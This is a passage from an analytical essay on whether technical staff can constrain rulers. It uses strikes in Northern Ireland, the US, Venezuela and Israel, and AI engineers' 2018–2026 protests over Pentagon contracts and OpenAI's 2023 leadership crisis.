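Part of the reason is that air traffic can shrink one flight at a time, whereas an electricity grid can collapse if output falls too far below demand. Planners in Northern Ireland put the safe minimum at 350 to 450 megawatts, about half of normal demand, although the system ran below that for a while in 1974. An automated enforcement system resembles both, because its cameras fail one at a time but share a processing centre.

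Reagan also had to consider that if he gave the controllers what they wanted after an illegal strike, other federal unions might try the same thing. Similarly, if a ruler pays off 200 engineers, the electricity workers may make their own demands the following week, so a concession can cost him much more than the engineers receive.

### Venezuela's oil company, 2002–03

Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA) earned most of Venezuela's export revenue, so its staff could deprive the government of money by stopping work. In December 2002, the opposition to President Hugo Chávez called a general strike to force a new election. Nearly half of PDVSA's roughly 40,000 employees joined, including many managers and technicians.

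Earlier that year, Chávez had dismissed several of the company's senior managers, which contributed to the protests before a failed coup in April. When he returned to power, he tried conciliation and reinstated them. That did not prevent the December strike, and this time he dismissed more than 18,000 people. The authorities issued arrest warrants for leaders of the organizations behind the strike, including the union leader Carlos Ortega, who later received a 16-year sentence.

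Oil production fell from about 3 million barrels a day to well under 1 million. At $25 a barrel, losing 2 million barrels a day costs $50 million a day, or $3 billion over two months. That is roughly $167,000 for each person dismissed, many times an ordinary Venezuelan salary. The staff wanted Chávez to face the voters, which for him could have meant losing power. If they had only wanted money, the two sides would have had plenty to bargain over.

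Chávez restored much of the production within months with loyal employees, retired staff, soldiers and contractors. The government said output had recovered fully, but outside estimates stayed lower. The company also lost much of its technical knowledge through the dismissals. Chávez had replaced able opponents with less experienced people he trusted, much as Egorov and Sonin would expect. He stayed in office until his death in 2013.

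Staff at Intesa, a joint venture that ran PDVSA's information systems, also stopped work, and the government accused them of sabotage. Whether or not the accusation was true, PDVSA depended on people it did not employ for access to its own computers.

It is hard to say how much of the damage PDVSA's staff caused, because tanker crews also refused to move oil and many private businesses closed. The Venezuelan economy was about a quarter smaller in the first quarter of 2003 than a year earlier, but that fall reflects the whole strike and the political crisis around it. The lost oil is a better measure of the staff's own effect, though the tanker crews contributed to that loss too. The wider strike faded by February, leaving the dismissed staff to face the government alone.

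### Israeli air force reservists, 2023 and 2025

Israel's air force relies on reservists, who fly alongside full-time crews and train far more often than the law requires. They can therefore weaken the force legally by ceasing to volunteer. In January 2023, the government announced a plan to limit the power of the Supreme Court. In March, 37 of the 40 reserve pilots in one fighter squadron said they would miss a day of training in protest. In July, 1,142 air force reservists, including 235 fighter pilots and 173 drone operators, said they would stop volunteering if parliament passed the first major part of the plan.

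Over 90% of the squadron's reserve pilots joined the protest. Their share of all air force pilots is unknown, because Israel does not publish how many it has. A pilot needs about three years of training and then more time to gain experience, so the government could not have replaced 235 pilots quickly. Ministers condemned the reservists, while military commanders mostly tried to persuade them to change their minds.

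The government gave way once. In late March, the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, called for a pause because the dispute was harming the military. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that he was dismissing Gallant. Huge crowds protested that night, and the main trade union federation called a general strike the next day. Netanyahu then suspended the plan and later kept Gallant in office. The reservists had given Gallant much of his argument, but nobody can tell whether it would have persuaded Netanyahu without the crowds and the strike.

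The government went ahead despite the letter with 1,142 signatures, and Parliament passed the law on 24 July. The Supreme Court struck it down the following January, but that was the judges' decision and should not be credited to the pilots.

When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the main reservists' protest group suspended its campaign and urged its members to report for duty, so it never became clear how long the air force could have coped. This fits well with McMahon and Slantchev's argument that an outside enemy keeps guards loyal, although the reservists were defending their country and not a particular government.

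In April 2025, nearly 1,000 current and former air force reservists signed a letter asking the government to bring home the hostages in Gaza, even if that meant ending the war. They did not threaten to stop serving, but the military decided to dismiss signatories in active reserve service, and some people withdrew their names. Members of other units published similar letters, but the government continued the war.

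The military thus responded more harshly to a request in 2025 than to a threat in 2023. One explanation is that many of the 2025 signatories had already retired, so dismissing the few who still served did little to weaken the air force. But commanders may also have been stricter because the country was at war.

### What replacement cost

| Case | Who took part | Share of the staff | Time to replace them | Offers and threats | Result |
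|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | Power-station workers, number unknown | Unknown, but supply fell to about 40% | At least two years, by the Army's estimate | Part of the agreement delayed, troops on standby | The Executive collapsed |
| United States, 1981 | About 13,000 controllers | About three-quarters | Days for a reduced service, about ten years for full staffing | A raise, then a 48-hour ultimatum | Over 11,000 lost their jobs |
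| Venezuela, 2002–03 | Over 18,000 dismissed | Nearly half of all employees | Months for much of the output, far longer for the expertise | Earlier reinstatement of managers, then dismissals and arrest warrants | Chávez stayed in power |
| Israel, 2023 | 1,142 signatories in July | Unknown | About three years for a new pilot | Condemnation and talks | A pause in March, but the law passed in July |

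The two governments that replaced their staffs stayed in power but suffered the effects for many years. The United States had fewer flights at first and a shortage of controllers for about a decade. Venezuela lost billions of dollars in oil sales within weeks, along with much of the knowledge it needed to run the industry. Neither government had to restore everything at once. Reagan could tell passengers to wait, and Chávez could rely on reserves and reduced sales until production picked up.

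A ruler in the middle of an uprising might not have that option. Few people will notice if his enforcement system loses a quarter of its usual strength on a quiet day, but when a crowd marches on the palace, the same loss could decide whether he survives. Operators are therefore most dangerous to him at such moments. The Ulster strikers knew that their own leverage also depended on timing. Kelly told Murray that if they did not strike in May, the long summer days would force them to wait until October or November.

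The cases only weakly support the security chief's claim that small staffs revolt more easily. The controllers and the oil workers numbered in the thousands, and the 13,000 controllers were closer in number to a police force than to a staff of 200. Both groups organized without much difficulty because they had unions, professional associations or a political opposition behind them. The Ulster power workers were the most successful, but they also had the most outside help, so we can't attribute their success to their small number.

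All four governments had also won elections. Most of the American strikers risked their jobs rather than their lives, and the Israeli reservists could publish their names and go home. A dictator could hold an engineer's family hostage or put a soldier behind her chair. That might get her back to the control room, though technical staff can react badly to soldiers at work, as the middle managers in Belfast did. None of these systems ran itself, either. A power station in 1974 needed people on every shift, whereas software may run unattended for weeks.

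### Settlements that nobody hears about

Open defiance gets into newspapers and archives, but a quiet pay rise seldom does. This can distort the historical record. If 100 technical staffs threatened to stop work, governments might settle privately with 80 of them, break the strikes of 15 and give in to the other five after a strike. A historian who could find only the 20 strikes would conclude that technical staffs lose three times out of four, although 85 of the 100 got what they wanted. She would also conclude that governments rarely buy anyone off, although they did so in four-fifths of the cases.

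In the table, the Executive's concession, the controllers' raise and the reinstatement of PDVSA's managers all failed to prevent or end a strike. These cases don't show that offers usually fail, because the table leaves out offers that prevented a strike.

Even a complete list of settlements would not show whether the finance minister or the security chief is right. If a ruler raises his engineers' pay and they stay at work, the minister can say he bought their loyalty cheaply, and the chief can say they frightened him into paying. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether the engineers had organized before the raise and how much they would have accepted without organizing. The ruler has good reason to hide both, since other staffs might learn from the example.

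The 1977 strike may be a rare example of a successful offer. On 27 April, six days before the strike began, the British minister Roy Mason announced an order for two ships, worth some £70 million, for the Belfast shipyard, whose workers had eventually walked out in 1974. Two days later, a large majority at a shipyard meeting voted against joining the strike. Phoenix reports that officials later agreed that recent economic successes had helped the government. The workers had other reasons to vote as they did, and the order may have been coming anyway. If the order did buy their loyalty, the contract is the only public evidence of it.

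## What have AI engineers' collective protests achieved?

The strikers in those disputes ran power stations, oil wells and radar rooms. AI engineers build software that a government could use to do the enforcement, and they have protested several times about how governments use it. Those protests give some idea of how fast such people can organize, how their pay affects them, and how many will do more than sign a letter.

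### A letter against a deadline

At the start of 2026, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, the US defence department. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the company would not let the military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" instead. Its head, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree, and threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work.

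Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The Pentagon was asking both companies for what Anthropic had refused, and the signatories wanted their employers to refuse too. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote. They thought the tactic could work only as long as nobody knew where the others stood.

On the evening before the deadline, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* counted more than 160 signatories from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Mr Branding's blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gives 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI for 28 February. The blog is a weak source, but its figures fit an earlier count of over 450 in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The total had reached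 nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

The signatures came quickly, but from a small part of either workforce. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employs nearly 200,000 people, and OpenAI fewer than 10,000. By 28 February, about 0.3% of Alphabet's employees and at least 0.9% of OpenAI's had signed. Even if everyone who signed later worked for Google, Alphabet's share rose only to about 0.4%. Most of Alphabet's employees don't work on AI, so support was probably higher among the people whose work the Pentagon wanted.

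The signatories may also have misjudged the companies' problem. If each company wanted to refuse but was afraid to do so alone, it would help to know that the others would refuse too. But the companies were also competing for contracts. Suppose a company that accepts loses the equivalent of 50 in staff and reputation, and brings in 200 if it is the only one to accept or 70 if all three do. Its net gain is then 150 or 20, compared with zero for refusing. As with a divide-and-conquer offer, each company does better by accepting, no matter what the others do, and it has the most to gain when it knows the others will refuse.

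OpenAI's behaviour fits the second description better. It made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI claimed its contract protected the same two limits, although some analysts found wide loopholes in it. After staff protested and customers boycotted the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned. The promise to renegotiate is the closest thing to a success for the February letter, and the customers may deserve as much credit for it as the staff.

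Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders give a court their views. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was one of them.

Anthropic won one case and lost the other. On 27 August, a judge in California set aside a Pentagon designation made under one law. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation made under a different law, so the Pentagon can still exclude the company. It is hard to say whether the brief influenced the California judge.

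According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the Washington majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its limits through Claude's training. A ruler would have the same worry about any developer who can build a refusal into software before delivering it.

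The brief may have had more effect on Google's own negotiations with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, campaigned inside the company against a deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the brief reminded officials of an earlier staff revolt and made some fear that Google might back out again. Turner thinks this helped stall the talks. Google signed two months after OpenAI.

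On Monday 27 April, more than 600 Google employees sent a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work, because Google could not know what the military did with its models on secret networks. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed under their own names. Google signed the deal a few hours later, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). A week later, the letter had about 1,000 signatures, equal to 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce.

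The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's model, Gemini, for any lawful government purpose. It includes a statement that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google can't veto lawful uses and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Lawyers quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) consider these terms weaker than OpenAI's, judging by the part that OpenAI has published. Google apparently accepted worse terms even though its staff had two more months to organize than OpenAI's.

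Participation was higher at DeepMind but still low. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter against military contracts, about 5% of the laboratory according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. About two-fifths of the April 2026 signatories worked there, according to NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*, or roughly 240 of the first 600. Two years of campaigning had not brought in many more people, and the 2026 share was about 6% of the laboratory, or less if it had grown since 2024.

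### Why Google gave way in 2018

The revolt that Pentagon officials remembered was over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The signers made up nearly 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees at the time, almost ten times the share that signed the April 2026 letter.

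The Pentagon continued Project Maven after losing Google as a supplier, and Amazon and Microsoft took over Google's work. Kahawatungu's *Google staff resign in backlash over its AI contracts with military* explains that the software company Palantir now supplies Maven Smart Systems, which helps the military select targets and uses models from several leading AI companies. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Its engineers had been able to stop Google for about seven years, but to stop Maven they would have needed the engineers at every other possible supplier to join them.

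Google had also made organizing harder in the meantime. A former engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2024, Google fired 28 employees who had protested against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Layoffs across the industry and the prospect that AI will replace some engineers have made staff less sure of finding another job.

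Turner found a way around some of this. He posted a message about the Pentagon's demands in a DeepMind discussion channel, noted which colleagues reacted with a heart, and wrote to them privately. About 250 people signed his petition to Dean within a day or two. (Of course, a manager could have read the same list of hearts.)

The biggest change between 2018 and 2026 was in how much Google stood to lose by refusing a government contract. Suppose, using invented figures, that each ordinary engineer who leaves costs Google $10 million. Google should then be willing to lose up to 20 of them to keep a $200 million contract. If it also fears losing $5 billion of other business because the government might treat it as it treated Anthropic, it should be willing to lose up to 520. This suggests why resignations that would have alarmed Google in 2018 might not change its decision in 2026.

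Turner reasoned similarly and concluded that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers left. A few hard-to-replace researchers might be enough, though, or even Dean alone. If Dean's departure would cost Google $6 billion in the example, that loss alone could outweigh the contract and the threat combined. Turner met Dean in March with a 25-page proposal for limits and oversight, and had arranged for several senior colleagues to support him if he confronted Pichai.

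As far as outsiders know, Dean never threatened to leave over the deal. Turner infers this from the lack of binding limits in the contract, but warns that readers can't check his account of events. Dean did leave in August to found a company with three colleagues, though no public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon. According to a later addition to Turner's essay, Pichai tried in several meetings to persuade the four to stay, so Dean probably had some leverage in the spring.

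### How OpenAI's staff brought back their chief executive

The most successful protest by AI engineers was over the leadership of OpenAI rather than military work. The company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday morning, more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. By that evening, more than 700 had signed. OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

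The OpenAI employees' letter shows that a technical staff of several hundred can reach 90% agreement in three days. The laboratory groups did much worse without talking, but OpenAI's employees could talk, and the letter let each of them see how many colleagues had already signed.

Microsoft had also promised jobs to all of them and then said it would match their pay, so an employee who signed could expect to be all right even if the board held out. In the number game that economists use to study coordination, this would be like paying a player who picks 7 almost as much when somebody else picks 1 as when everyone picks 7.

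The employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and the sale might have fallen through if the company collapsed. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $3 million if Altman returns and $1 million if he doesn't. Even if her signature has only one chance in 1,000 of deciding whether he returns, signing is worth an expected $2,000 to her, which is a lot for the small effort of signing a letter.

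Private rewards usually give operators a reason to stay out of a revolt, but at OpenAI they gave hundreds of people a reason to join one. The board had the legal power to run the company, so from its side this was a successful revolt by a small technical elite, though Altman could see the same people as loyal supporters who rescued him. A ruler whose engineers would lose their fortunes if he fell might be glad that they could organize so quickly, but he would have to worry about a rival who could guarantee those fortunes, as Microsoft came close to doing.

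It is impossible to separate the effect of money from that of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board, which barely explained its decision. Employees never had to carry out the threat, and it may have been partly a bluff, since some reportedly had no great wish to work for Microsoft.

By comparison, 93 OpenAI employees had signed "We Will Not Be Divided" by the day after the deadline in February 2026. The signatories asked OpenAI to turn down a customer. Nobody's shares would have risen if they had succeeded, and no company had offered to hire everyone who signed.

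### What scarce researchers can earn

AI companies pay a few people far more than the finance minister's $1 million a year. In June 2025, Altman claimed that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making his rival look desperate, and Meta's chief technology officer told employees that such offers were for a small number of senior roles. But the New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta, which then doubled the offer. He accepted, having won the increase without organizing other workers.

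Employers also pay to keep people. In August 2025, OpenAI awarded many of its researchers and engineers special bonuses, reportedly worth millions of dollars for some of them, in instalments over two years. Someone due $4 million would give up $2 million by resigning in protest after the first year. DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff in Britain to stay away from competitors for up to a year. A ruler who feared that a rival might hire his engineers would want a similar arrangement.

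Companies made these payments to compete with one another rather than to silence critics of military work, but some employers have also used money or contracts to restrict criticism. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists revealed it. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind's contracts forbid researchers from ever disparaging the company.

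Money does not persuade everyone. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that many of Anthropic's employees had turned down offers from Meta, and that he would not match individual offers. He too had an interest in saying so. Resignations from good jobs are better evidence. Press reports name four people who left Google at least partly over its military work: Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, in June, and the researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori in October.

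### From signing to striking

About 1,000 people signed the April letter, and there was one named resignation for every 250 signatures. The true ratio of resignations to signatures is somewhat higher because others left anonymously. Still, the number of engineers who sign a letter is a poor estimate of how many will stop work.

A resignation also takes a critic out of the company. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC article in which a DeepMind employee said that people early in their careers could fill the jobs of those who leave, and called this "a changing of the guard". If 50 opponents leave one at a time and the company hires 50 people who don't mind military work, it has as many engineers as before and a more obedient staff.

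Liguori tried something closer to a strike. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped work by combining sick leave with holiday, as she told Biddle (2026) for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She acted alone, and the company could easily manage without her for a few days. She later decided that petitions had not been enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said in an interview reported by HR NEWS in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

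DeepMind's London staff are the closest to being able to do that together. In spring 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members there who voted supported asking Google to recognize the union. The result is weak evidence of support across the whole office, because the number of members is not public. Talks with the company failed. On 12 November, the union and a second one, Unite, asked a government committee to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that a vote covering about 1,200 employees was coming soon.

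The organizers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds. The company says a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also reports that British law limits unions to issues like working conditions. Staff could therefore win the vote without gaining any say over military contracts.

They have also discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini. The existing model would keep working, so the Pentagon might notice nothing for months. The strike would affect Google sooner. In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while competitors were releasing powerful new models. A further delay would give customers more reason to leave. Liguori argues that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that the companies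 can't withstand a strike. That is plausible, but by the start of December no group of AI engineers had tested it.

When Liguori resigned from DeepMind, she published the non-disparagement clause in her contract. Steinhorn reports that the company is now considering changing the clause for existing staff. That would be a much smaller concession than giving up a contract with the Pentagon.

### Would an autocrat's engineers behave the same way?

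The most obvious difference is that protesting against an autocrat would be more dangerous. The February signatories could hide their names, and most of them risked losing a job at worst. Even so, DeepMind employees told the BBC that people were afraid of retaliation and felt watched. If fewer than one in 100 Google employees will sign a letter, an autocrat might expect hardly any employees to sign one against him.

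But the low number of signatures at Google may be partly because its employees have other ways to restrain their government. They can vote and hope that a court or Congress will limit what the military does with AI. An engineer who watches an autocrat's drones aim at a crowd has no such hope, and she can see the harm, which for Google's employees is hidden on a classified network. She has more to fear from refusing but also a stronger reason to refuse, and it is hard to guess which would matter more.

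Most of the protesters developed AI systems rather than operating them. The Pentagon could wait for a dispute to end or buy from another supplier, and by May it had agreements with seven AI companies. An autocrat with only one capable laboratory would be more vulnerable to protests by its staff, although he could also give it orders that the Pentagon could not give Google.

He might make things worse for himself by forbidding engineers to resign. Google's strongest critics could leave, which was probably a relief to its management. Engineers who can't leave keep their passwords and may spend years looking for colleagues who share their objections.

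OpenAI's revolt would be the hardest to repeat, because it relied on a second employer that could afford to hire the whole staff and was near enough for them to start work within days. A foreign government could try to do the same by offering every engineer a visa and a job, but the ruler would probably take away their passports.
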